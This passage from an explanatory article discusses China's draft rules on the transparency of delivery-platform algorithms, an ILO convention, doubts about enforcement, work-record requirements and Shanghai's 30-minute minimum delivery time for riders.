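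Companies would also have to explain an algorithm's basic principles, purpose, main inputs and workings. Huang Kun, a researcher at a Chinese labour and social security institute, argues in Yicai's *让数千万人走出算法之困，新就业形态迎首部专属规章* (2026) that this is too limited to obstruct innovation. The requirements apply only to rules that affect workers' basic rights, such as pay, privacy and appeals. Without publishing its code, a platform could explain that lateness counts for more than distance, much as the EU directive requires.

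The International Labour Organization's Convention No. 193, adopted in June 2026, could eventually extend protections to countries without such laws. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries ratify them, so most riders cannot rely on it yet. Unions can already cite it when they ask their governments for new laws.

### Enforcement

China's earlier rules give riders good reason to doubt new ones. China Labour Bulletin's 2023 study says that official regulation came late and companies responded passively. The Next Web calls the 2021 labour guidance "widely acknowledged and narrowly implemented". It also says, without giving figures, that delivery times kept shrinking, which is hard to reconcile with the changes Meituan and Ele.me described in their registry entries.

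The October draft could make it easier to catch violations. Companies would have to let workers look up and download their work records, and keep those records for at least two years after a worker leaves, according to National Business Daily's *事关网约配送员、网约车司机、网约货运司机、网络主播权益保障* (2026). A rider who left the job after being hurt could still prove which orders he was carrying and when they were due. The internet regulator would lead oversight of algorithms. It would need technical staff to check whether a platform had left rule-breaking trips out of its assessments, because riders couldn't see that from their own records.

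Shanghai's 30-minute minimum has less legal force but is much easier to check. A rider who gets a short-distance order at 12:00 with a deadline of 12:25 can show with just a screenshot that the platform broke the rule.
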